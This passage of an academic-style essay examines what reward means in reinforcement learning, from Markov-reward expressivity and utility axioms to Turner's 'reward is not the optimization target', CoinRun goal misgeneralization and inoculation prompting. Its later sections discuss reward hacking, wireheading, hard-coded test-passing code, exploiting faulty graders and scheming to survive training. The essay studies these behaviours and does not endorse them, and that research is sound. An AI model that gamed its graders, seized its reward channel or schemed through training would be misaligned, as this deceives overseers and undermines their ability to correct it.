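So the objection fails against explanations of how training changed an agent. It is much stronger against predictions of what the agent will do in new situations, because these depend on which features of the rewarded situations the agent learned to respond to. Dennett's argument doesn't help with such predictions. He thinks any adequate theory of intelligence must include some version of the law of effect, and if he is right, the law gives no reason to prefer one such theory over another. A theorist still has to say what the reinforcers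 are.

### A test for reward explanations

Together, these arguments suggest three conditions that a reward explanation should meet if it is to have content:

1. We can specify the reward independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.
2. The reward predicts how the behaviour will change when the environment changes.
3. The reward is simpler to describe than the behaviour.

The reward in the triviality proof fails the independence and simplicity conditions because it is a copy of the policy. A reward for reaching the coin does better, though in the three-cell corridor "it always goes right" is just as simple. The reward becomes useful when someone moves the coin, because it predicts that the agent will turn round. If the agent keeps going right, the explanation was wrong, but it still made a testable prediction. Simplicity is the least exact of the three conditions, because the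 length of a description depends on the vocabulary available.

AlphaZero's reward meets all three. The rules of Go are much older than the program, and its designers fixed the reward before it played a game. The reward takes one line to state, while the policy covers far more positions than anyone could list. We can also derive a distinctive prediction from it. Because a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty, AlphaZero should give up points for safety when it is ahead, whereas a program rewarded for its winning margin should keep taking territory. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero does play safe when ahead.

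We can make such predictions without any record of the program's training. Dennett imagines two chess programs that learn by playing each other overnight, with nobody recording the games. In the morning, a person can still predict their moves by asking what would be best for a player who wants to win. A Skinnerian without the records would have to work out the best move in the same way, and then conclude that the program must have been rewarded for similar moves.

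The accuracy of these predictions is limited by the predictor's skill at chess, and making them means assuming the rest of the program. Roitblat points out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a search procedure, and a network that turns board positions into move probabilities. It never had to learn that players take turns, or that it can't pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. He adds that there is no evidence it could learn Monopoly. The reward explains why AlphaZero prefers some legal moves to others, but not why it considers only legal moves.

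The squirrel's reward is simple too, but it is harder to specify independently because Silver and colleagues chose it themselves. They describe it in one place as food consumption and in another as satiation. The two would lead to different behaviour, since a squirrel that maximised consumption would keep eating when it was full. But both are compatible with burying nuts, so we can't tell from the burying which is right.

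The theorist also has to choose a discount factor, γ. If a step is one day and γ is 0.9, a nut eaten in 100 days is worth less than a thirty-thousandth of a nut eaten now, so burying it is hardly worth the effort. If γ is 0.99, it is worth more than a third. Someone who picks 0.99 because squirrels bury nuts has used the behaviour to set the discount, when the reward was supposed to explain the behaviour.

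A biologist could do better by following Meehl. The biologist could use lever-pressing experiments to find out what reinforces a squirrel's behaviour and how quickly the effect weakens as the delay before food grows, then predict when the squirrel should bury nuts and when it should stop.

The prediction might well fail. Dennett describes a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, and goes inside to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks again. One wasp did this forty times. A reward for getting the cricket safely inside would have predicted the normal behaviour but not the repeated checks.

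Squirrels might bury nuts in the same inflexible way. If a squirrel kept burying them for years in an enclosure where fresh nuts appeared every day, hunger would be a poor explanation of the habit. A theorist could then say that the squirrel's real reward was reproductive success, another reward that Silver and colleagues suggest. But unless the theorist had named that reward beforehand and could say what it predicted, this explanation would be no better than deciding afterwards that the innovator had a calling.

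## Reward read as a preference ordering or as evidence of value

A reward explanation needs an account of what the reward stands for, and researchers have offered two. In Abel and Ho's account, a reward function means the ranking of policies it produces. In the other, the reward an agent receives is evidence about something else that the agent values, and it can be wrong, just as a thermometer reading can be wrong about the temperature.

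### Rankings that no reward produces

Suppose Bob is a robot that alternates between two corridors, east and west, at every step. Its only choice is whether to keep left or right. Alice, the designer, doesn't mind which, as long as Bob keeps to the same side in both corridors so that people know where to walk. Bob has four deterministic policies, LL, RR, LR and RL, with the east corridor written first. Alice accepts only LL and RR.

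Abel and colleagues call this a set of acceptable policies. In their main definition, a reward function captures the set if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. The reward must also be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

No Markov reward captures Alice's task. If Bob starts in the east corridor and γ is 0.9, the steps there have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and the steps in the west corridor have a total weight of about 4.74. Bob's choices don't affect these weights. Writing e for the rewards in the east corridor and w for those in the west, the returns are

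V(LL) = 5.26 e_L + 4.74 w_L

V(RR) = 5.26 e_R + 4.74 w_R

V(LR) = 5.26 e_L + 4.74 w_R

V(RL) = 5.26 e_R + 4.74 w_L

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two, because each pair contains all four rewards once:

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

If LL and RR both had a return of v, and LR and RL both had less, the left side would be 2v and the right side less than 2v, so no choice of the four rewards can work. Giving LL and RR different returns doesn't help, because if each of them beat both LR and RL, the left side would still be larger.

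Abel and colleagues prove their theorem with the opposite task, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states, and the same equation rules that out. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, where any direction will do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why Markov rewards can't express such tasks. A Markov reward in effect gives each state a set of best actions, and any policy that always chooses from these sets is optimal. If left and right are both among the best actions in both corridors, LR is as good as LL. Similarly, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

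Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the policies in a set differed more from each other. The theorem does not establish that every environment contains a task that Markov rewards cannot express, though Abel and Ho informally restate it that way. An environment with a single state has no such task, because a reward can single out any set of actions there.

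Alice can solve her problem by including the side Bob used last in the state. A reward of −1 for changing sides then makes always-left and always-right the best policies. The theorem therefore limits what rewards based only on the latest step can express, but it doesn't show that a reward must be more than a single number.

### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues' theorem concerns rankings of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. A Markov reward, with a discount that may differ from step to step, can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

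- Completeness: for any two gambles, the goal either prefers one or counts them as equally good. It cannot leave them unranked.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
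- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history. In terms of u, the fifth is

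u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A is the history A with the step t in front.

The first four axioms are enough to define a kind of reward, the change in utility that each new step brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom gives the simpler rule u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), in which the reward r(t) depends only on the step t. The ranking then fixes the reward function, except that we can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number.

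Alice's task breaks the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to weaken or remove a later preference but not to reverse it. She wants Bob to keep to the same side in the west corridor as it did in the east, so her preference between left and right in the west reverses depending on which side Bob kept to earlier.

Some cautious goals violate it too. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. As with Bob, a Markov reward can produce this behaviour if the state records the first payment. But other attitudes to risk violate independence, and recording more history in the state wouldn't fix that. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues also doubt completeness, because a walk on the beach and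 eating breakfast may have no common measure.

Psychologists have shown that people's choices often break the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and people may pursue a consistent goal badly. This reply protects the theorem, but it also means we can't identify someone's goal from their choices alone.

### Goals with several parts

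In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that animals and people have several goals at once, which a single number can't adequately represent. Silver and colleagues had said that a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that some sensible compromises never get the highest reward, whatever the weights.

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast policy that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a slow one that scores 0 and 10, and a moderate one that scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the moderate policy always gets 4, while either the fast or the slow one gets at least 5. The moderate policy therefore never gets the highest reward, though many people would choose it.

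However, this objection applies only to weighted sums, and a single number can still rank the moderate policy highest. If we grade each policy by the lower of its two scores, the moderate one gets 4 and the others get 0. The robot would need to remember its scores so far, as Bob needed to remember which side it had used.

Lexicographic goals, in which one objective has absolute priority and the next only breaks ties, are a harder case. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a "safety first" goal, for which any chance of a disaster, however small, is worse than any safe outcome. This breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity, which would require some gamble that includes the disaster to be as good as a safe outcome. By a theorem from the 1950s, a ranking that obeys the other three axioms can still be represented by a list of numbers that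 we compare in order, looking at the second only if the first is tied.

In practice, a very large penalty often works instead. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so some penalty is large enough to make the safest ones score highest. But the size needed depends on the environment, so Alice couldn't choose one penalty that works everywhere. It is also unclear how many people want safety to take absolute priority, since a robot with that priority would never cross a road if staying put were even slightly safer.

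Constraints raise a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the average of another at or above some limit can break independence. Suppose a taxi must maximise its income while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 5 with a score of −1. B isn't allowed, so A is better. But if each plan is mixed equally with plan C, which earns nothing and has a safety score of 1, the mixture with A earns 0.5 on average, while the mixture with B earns 2.5 and just meets the limit, so B's mixture is better. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis as they define it. But a company that limits its average accident rate isn't obviously irrational, so the example could equally be a reason not to require independence of every goal.

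Using several rewards makes more tasks expressible. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, can be specified by some Markov reward with several components. For Alice's corridors, two scores are enough. One goes up when Bob keeps right in the east corridor and down when it keeps right in the west, in amounts that give RR a total of 0. The other does the reverse. LL and RR get 0 on both scores, while LR and RL each fall below 0 on one of them.

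Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but it has given animals separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in judging value, records a higher value for food when an animal is hungry and for drink when it is thirsty. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this region might use a common scale, but they think the changes in relative value count against a single objective.

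This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the state includes hunger and thirst, a single reward function can give more for a drink when the animal is thirsty. The better argument is that an animal can change its route as soon as it becomes thirsty if it has learned the amounts of food and water in each place separately. If it has learned only a total for each place, it would have to learn the values again.

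Separate rewards would also be easier to interpret. If a self-driving car has separate scores for travel time, energy use and expected harm, an investigator can see how it traded them off in a crash. With only one score, the investigator learns little except that the chosen action had the highest expected return.

### Reward as evidence

If a reward means the ranking it produces, an agent can't learn from its rewards that those rewards were mistaken. Yet people seem to make a similar discovery when they decide that a food they crave isn't worth eating. Treating reward as evidence of value allows for such mistakes, and this idea has two precursors in AI research.

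*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it, so the robot has to infer θ from what the human does. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it will make coffee without wanting to drink any.

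In one example, the reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to the human, compared with 1 for one of each. But if the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely and assumes that the human makes whatever is worth most, it can infer from two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 from the robot's choice. The action with the highest immediate reward is therefore not always the best evidence of what someone values.

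*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) separates the true reward from the reward the agent observes. A corruption function, which can differ in every state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In the paper's boat-racing example, the two usually agree, but the boat can find a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. An agent might also take control of the reward channel, which researchers call wireheading. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can be interpreted within the corrupted-reward framework.

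de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, applies the idea to people and animals. He starts from a puzzle about what in us corresponds to the reward function. It should be simple enough to come from innate signals, because it has to correct our estimates of value from moment to moment. It should also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. De Font-Reaulx thinks nothing in us meets both demands.

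Innate signals from food, sex and bodily harm are simple enough to serve as rewards. But if they are what we ultimately pursue, science and love are only means of getting more of the positive ones, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. People don't usually see their lives that way. They regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem, for example, and can sometimes stop when they reflect on it.

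Alternatively, reward might consist in achieving goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. It is much more plausible that people want these things for their own sake. But acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target. If that target is another acquired goal, we have to ask how we learned that one. A proof also seems to work very differently from calories as a signal for correcting estimates of value.

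De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate reward signals from what the mind tries to maximise, a hidden quantity called "basic value". In his account, reward signals are innate and simple, and they are evidence about basic value. He compares this to vision, where signals from the retina are evidence of how far away something is, but we perceive the distance rather than the signals. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar proposal. In its example, someone eats escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, for the first time and takes enjoying them as evidence that they are good.

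In the formal model, a parameter θ that the agent never observes determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. After each step, the agent receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. It values an action by averaging over the remaining possibilities. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the observation is the basic value itself.

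An agent doesn't have to do these Bayesian calculations. It can put the observation into the ordinary temporal-difference update in place of the reward. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and the usual conditions for convergence hold, its estimates still converge on the right values as long as

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true parameter. The signal can be noisy, but it has to be right on average for every kind of step.

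For example, suppose eating a berry has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. With enough berries and a learning rate that gradually shrinks, the agent's estimate of that value settles at 1. But if a sweet has a basic value of −1 and always produces a signal of 3, the estimate settles at 3. De Font-Reaulx's example of this failure is sugar, for an agent whose basic value is healthy eating. A Bayesian agent might escape the error by using other evidence. For instance, it could want a doughnut less after reading on the packet that it has 600 calories.

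This explains how people can distrust their own rewards, but it leaves open what makes a signal wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's preferences fix the hidden parameter θ, but nobody outside an animal fixes it for the animal. If someone craves sugar all their life, their basic value could be healthy eating and their signal misleading, or their basic value could be sugar and their signal accurate. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and says that a man called Kurt could be pursuing holiness even if holiness doesn't exist. But to say that Kurt's signals mislead him, we need evidence of his basic value that doesn't come from the signals alone. Otherwise, we could choose a θ to fit anything he does.

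The accounts are also partly compatible. Basic value could itself represent a preference ordering, and reward signals could be evidence about it. They differ mainly on whether the agent's target is the signal or what the signal is evidence about.

### Whether an agent can change its reward

Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that an agent cannot learn its reward function. It has to come from a designer or from biology, because it sets the standard for whether learning is an improvement. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes can end up with grapes by accident or ignorance, but it cannot knowingly and competently choose them over cheese. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function wouldn't be truly responsible for what it does.

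One reply is that the agent could learn a new reward function using a higher-level one. Sripada answers that the higher-level function would then be the fixed one. Another reply is that rewards are like initial beliefs. People who start with different beliefs can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so agents with different rewards might also converge. Sripada thinks beliefs correspond instead to an agent's values and policies, which do change. On this view, the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which evidence doesn't change.

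Sripada's account is less rigid than it sounds. It holds that biology fixes only the basis on which people form attachments, so they can still become attached to new things. A child might enjoy watching athletic feats with their father and friends, and so become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The Lions themselves then become a source of reward.

Like Sripada, de Font-Reaulx holds that the ultimate target stays fixed while our estimates of value change. But Sripada would say the Lions fan has acquired a new source of reward, while de Font-Reaulx would say the fan has come to believe that the Lions have basic value.

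Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and lets an agent choose its own reward function. In his model, the agent picks a goal state and gets a reward of 1 only when it is there. To choose between goals, it uses the expected sum of future prediction errors. The intermediate estimates in this sum cancel out, which leaves

U = V − V̂

where V is the return that the agent will actually get from pursuing the goal and V̂ is the return it currently expects.

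Suppose the agent can reliably reach one goal with a return of 0.9, and expects that return. The difference between its actual and expected return is 0, so it no longer has a reason to choose that goal. An impossible goal also has a difference of 0 if the agent knows it will fail. A goal with an expected return of 0.2 and an actual return of 0.7 has a difference of 0.5, so the agent chooses it. The agent can't keep the difference high for long by making everything rewarding, because it would soon expect those rewards.

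Gershman admits that this isn't yet a practical algorithm. It also doesn't refute Sripada. The agent chooses its goals using a rule that it doesn't choose. Gershman also says that any model of this kind can be rewritten as a standard model with a larger state.

His evidence from children's play does suggest that people set themselves goals that nobody has rewarded. In one experiment, some pencils on a wall were easy for four- and five-year-olds to reach and others required a jump. Most children took an easy one when an adult told them to get a pencil, but they preferred to jump when the adult suggested making a game of it. In another experiment, all the children who had to fetch some stickers walked straight to them, but most of those who were playing followed a spiral on the floor.

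### Observations that would favour one account

If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists take this as a sign that the rat had a goal and not just a habit. But all the accounts here could explain this behaviour, so we need more specific tests.

If an animal preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, that would be evidence against the idea that its rewards express a single ranking. So would finding that no amount of one good could make up for a small loss of another. The experimenter would have to keep hunger and thirst constant, because an animal with a single ranking could still choose differently as they change.

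To test whether rewards are evidence, we could offer people a pleasant signal that they know is artificial. Knowing its source should make the signal less attractive if it is only evidence, but should make no difference if the signal is itself the target. Addiction is a difficult case for de Font-Reaulx because people can know where the pleasure comes from and still plan carefully to get it. Gershman describes people who go from doctor to doctor until one prescribes the drug they want. De Font-Reaulx could reply that the signal works like an optical illusion, which persists even when we know about it. But people who know that two lines are the same length don't usually bet that one is longer, so he would need independent evidence that addiction stops people from correcting for the illusion.

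Cases where people stop wanting something without expecting it to feel any worse would support him. Suppose someone loses interest in a favourite dish after learning how the animals were kept, even though they expect it to taste the same. The experimenter would have to rule out that they were just avoiding guilt, which could itself be a negative reward signal.

Sripada's account could be tested on Lions fans who always watch alone, long after their fathers and friends have lost interest and the team has stopped playing well. If a Lions win could still make them learn an unrelated habit, as sunflower seeds make a rat learn to press a lever, the team would have become a source of reward. If the effect faded once the original pleasures were gone, the team was probably only a sign of them.

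Gershman's account predicts that a goal becomes less attractive as people master it, even if the reward stays the same. Studies he cites found that adults and four-year-olds prefer tasks at which they are improving. To explain some other findings, he makes differing assumptions about what people or animals expect. Pigeons chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always did, provided that coloured lights told them in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of the risky option, so it kept turning out better than they expected. But he explains why some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid a genetic test by saying that they are too optimistic. These opposite assumptions let the theory explain both seeking information and avoiding it. A proper test would measure an animal's expectations separately, then use them to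 predict whether it will seek or avoid information. Gershman has taken a step towards this. He expects longer delays before the food to make pigeons more pessimistic, and they prefer the risky option mainly when the delay is long.

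## Reward read as a training signal, not as the agent's goal

The accounts in the previous section differ on what an agent maximises, but they all assume that it maximises something. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, thinks we can't assume this about agents trained on reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward acts as a multiplier on changes to an agent's parameters. It makes some behaviour more likely, but the resulting agent need not represent reward, let alone want it.

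### What an update strengthens

In the policy-gradient update, the return only scales the change to the parameters. The rest of the change depends on how the network computed its action. We can see why this matters in a version of the corridor where the agent starts in the middle cell, the episode ends after one step, and the coin is always on the right during training.

Suppose the agent's log-odds of going right (the logarithm of the chance of going right divided by the chance of going left) are

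z = b + wc

Here c is the output of a coin detector, which is positive when the coin is on the right and equally negative when it is on the left. The parameter b is a plain tendency to go right, and w sets how strongly the agent follows the coin. Both start at 0. If p is the current chance of going right, a step right with return G changes them by

Δb = ηG(1 − p) and Δw = ηG(1 − p)c

A step left earns 0 and changes nothing.

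The return appears in both changes, so a larger reward speeds up learning without favouring "go to the coin" over "go right". The balance between the two tendencies depends on c, the strength of the detector. Suppose several agents train with the same reward function until each goes right 99 per cent of the time, and someone then moves the coin to the left. If c was 1 in training, the tendencies cancel and the agent chooses at random. If c was 0.5, the agent walks away from the coin 94 per cent of the time, and if c was 2, it walks to the coin 94 per cent of the time.

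The network might also contain a detector for "this step will bring reward". Training would then strengthen the agent's use of it by the same rule, but it can't strengthen a detector the network doesn't have. This calculation leaves out the new detectors a deep network can form as it learns. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. He now says that training uses reward to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

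*Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that reinforcement learning is more like selective breeding than the usual comparison, giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. In its example, a breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit.

### Turner's two claims

Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that value reward above everything else. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward.

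In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the AI works out that the button changes its network, Turner still sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has strengthened its ways of dealing with rubbish, and it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. It might even avoid the button if it foresees that pressing it would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

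Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but this doesn't guarantee that they aim for reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't generally make that their aim. Selection for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. None of this shows that training is unlikely to produce a reward optimiser.

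Turner claims that reward isn't a utility function, because it doesn't express how good different outcomes are. That seems too strong, since Alice can choose a reward function precisely because it ranks policies as she does, and Abel and Ho describe that ranking correctly. But training doesn't give the agent that ranking. As we saw, rewards of 1 and 7 for the same coin imply the same ranking but change the learner by different amounts.

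We can accept that reward is a training signal and still reject the claim that it is not the agent's goal, because a purely mechanical update could produce a network that seeks reward. Turner himself thinks the first claim holds for any algorithm that uses reward to calculate updates, but that the second might depend on the algorithm.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already seen an agent learn to "go right" in practice, as they reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and in the standard training levels it is always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent tended to miss it and run to the end of the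 level.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later run of the experiment, in which the agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In testing, it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, slightly more often than a program that kept moving right with some jumps, which got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

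Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another group repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The corridor calculation suggests that this is because a rewarded step towards a coin on the left still strengthens w but pushes b back down.

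CoinRun is good evidence that a reward function can leave an agent's goal undetermined. It is weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because an agent that wanted reward and had learned that reward comes from the right-hand end would have behaved the same way. These agents were also trained only on the game, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

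### Why a capable learner might aim at reward

An idealised learner that keeps a separate value for every state and action, and tries them all often enough, is certain to converge on the policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that this guarantee could force an agent to become a drug addict. Suppose it can stay at home for ever and receive a reward of 1 a day, or travel for a hundred days to take a drug that gives a single reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, staying at home is worth 100 and the journey is worth about 366, so the best policy is to go. But the agent can discover this only by trying the drug, and Turner argues that an agent that tried everything in the real world would quickly kill itself. So he thinks the convergence theorems have very little bearing on real agents.

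Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a more worrying objection in the discussion below the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Suppose that in 5 per cent of training tasks, a faulty grader accepts only a wrong answer. A model that always does the task properly earns 95 per cent of the available reward, while one that works out what the grader will accept can earn all of it.

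The strength of this argument depends on how often reward differs from success at the task. Lukas Finnveden noted in the same discussion that Turner's picture is plausible if the two differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward. It is less plausible if small differences turn up all the time, as they do when people rate a model's answers. Steve Byrnes, who studies AI that might learn as the brain does, replied to Christiano that an agent might come to like completing tasks before it has met many such differences. If it is clever enough by then, it can avoid experiences that would change what it likes.

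Turner's essay analyses agents that learn without a model of what their actions lead to, and in 2023 he added a note restricting it to policy-gradient methods of that kind. Agents that plan can predict reward, but in *Reward Function Design* Byrnes explains why even they may not aim at it. In the designs he has in mind, the agent judges a plan with its learned value function, and the real reward function affects that value function only after the agent has carried out the plan. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which Byrnes describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

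Further training would bring the value function closer to the reward function, but Byrnes doesn't think that would be safe. An agent whose motives match the reward function too closely will exploit errors in that function. If its reward included human feedback, for example, it might kidnap people's families to get better ratings. If training stops early enough to prevent this, the agent's motives depend on what it happened to experience early in training.

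He also argues that almost every reward function in the literature depends only on observable behaviour. Such a function can't distinguish punishing a lie from punishing getting caught in a lie. The corridor problem involves the same kind of ambiguity, which moving the coin can resolve. Changing the training examples alone can't resolve it for lying, because no example in which the lie goes undetected will carry a penalty.

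### Two meanings of "goal"

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "goal". It can mean a target state, a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. It can also mean a success metric, the quantity that the agent uses to learn which states are worth pursuing. In the corridor, being at the coin may be a target state, and the return is the success metric. Turner claims that reward doesn't usually become an agent's target state, which could be true even though reward is the success metric.

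If developers freeze a model's parameters after training, new rewards can no longer change its target states. But an agent that learns throughout its life, the kind Sutton hopes to build, needs some measure of value to decide when to pursue its present targets and when to look for better ones. If we describe reward only as something that shaped the agent's habits in the past, we leave out this continuing need.

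The claim that an agent pursues reward is ambiguous in another way, which Byrnes illustrates in a comment on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay about how reward-seeking might emerge. He uses Silver and Sutton's example of an agent whose reward combines its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. One possible agent takes over the computer that calculates its reward and sets the number to infinity. A second forces the user to exercise forever under threat of death, which scores very well on the formula. A third suggests a sensible routine and encourages the user. Only the first agent has the number itself as its goal, but the second may be just as dangerous.

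### The same behaviour under a different instruction

If reward works by updating a model, what the model learns from a rewarded action should depend on the circumstances in which it acted. Experiments on inoculation prompting support this. In this method, developers use the training prompts to request the behaviour they don't want, and they remove that request when people use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions to programming problems that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test in the prompt. For a second, inoculated version, they added an instruction to each training prompt that the code should work only on that test and fail on everything else. They then gave both versions ordinary prompts and also checked their programs on two hidden tests. The inoculated models cheated less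 and solved more problems. With two of the four inoculation instructions, they did better than the original model, although every solution in their training data was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write code in C#, worked much worse.

The method also worked in three other settings:

- **Restaurant reviews.** A model learned to score reviews from data in which mentioning ambience always went with a high score. Telling it during training to score such reviews higher prevented most of the resulting loss of accuracy on reviews with the opposite pattern.
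- **Flattery.** A model learned from arithmetic problems in which the user was always right. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.
- **Abusive replies.** Four out of five instructions that asked for mean or harassing replies reduced harassment later.

Wichers and colleagues used imitation instead of reward in these experiments, but the corridor calculation still applies, because imitation training raises the log-probability of the response it shows the model, as REINFORCE does after a return of 1. The factor of 1 − p in that calculation suggests why the method works. If an instruction already makes cheating 95 per cent likely, the factor is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 if cheating is 50 per cent likely, so training pushes the model less towards cheating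 in general. Consistent with this, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the Qwen model, no instruction drew out any cheating before training, yet some still worked.

Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in a blog post on the paper that Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking by using such instructions during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers of reward hacking in production training as evidence that rewarding hacks makes models misbehave more widely, and that inoculation partly prevents this.

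But inoculated models still learn the bad behaviour to some extent. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The inoculated models rarely misbehaved by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and even "You write insecure code" brought back some of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same weakness in two other remedies, mixing in other data and training the model further. Some of their models never misbehaved in standard tests, but did when the prompt contained reminders of the bad training examples.

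These results are strong evidence that models can learn different things from the same training target in different contexts. They don't show whether any of the models had reward as its goal.

### When training might produce reward-seekers

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat training as selection among patterns of computation inside a model. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, and find three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum:

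- **Reward-seeking**, or seeking something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the model behaves once people are using it.
- **Scheming**, which means seeking reward in order to survive training and pursue some other long-term goal afterwards.
- **A patchwork** of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model elsewhere.

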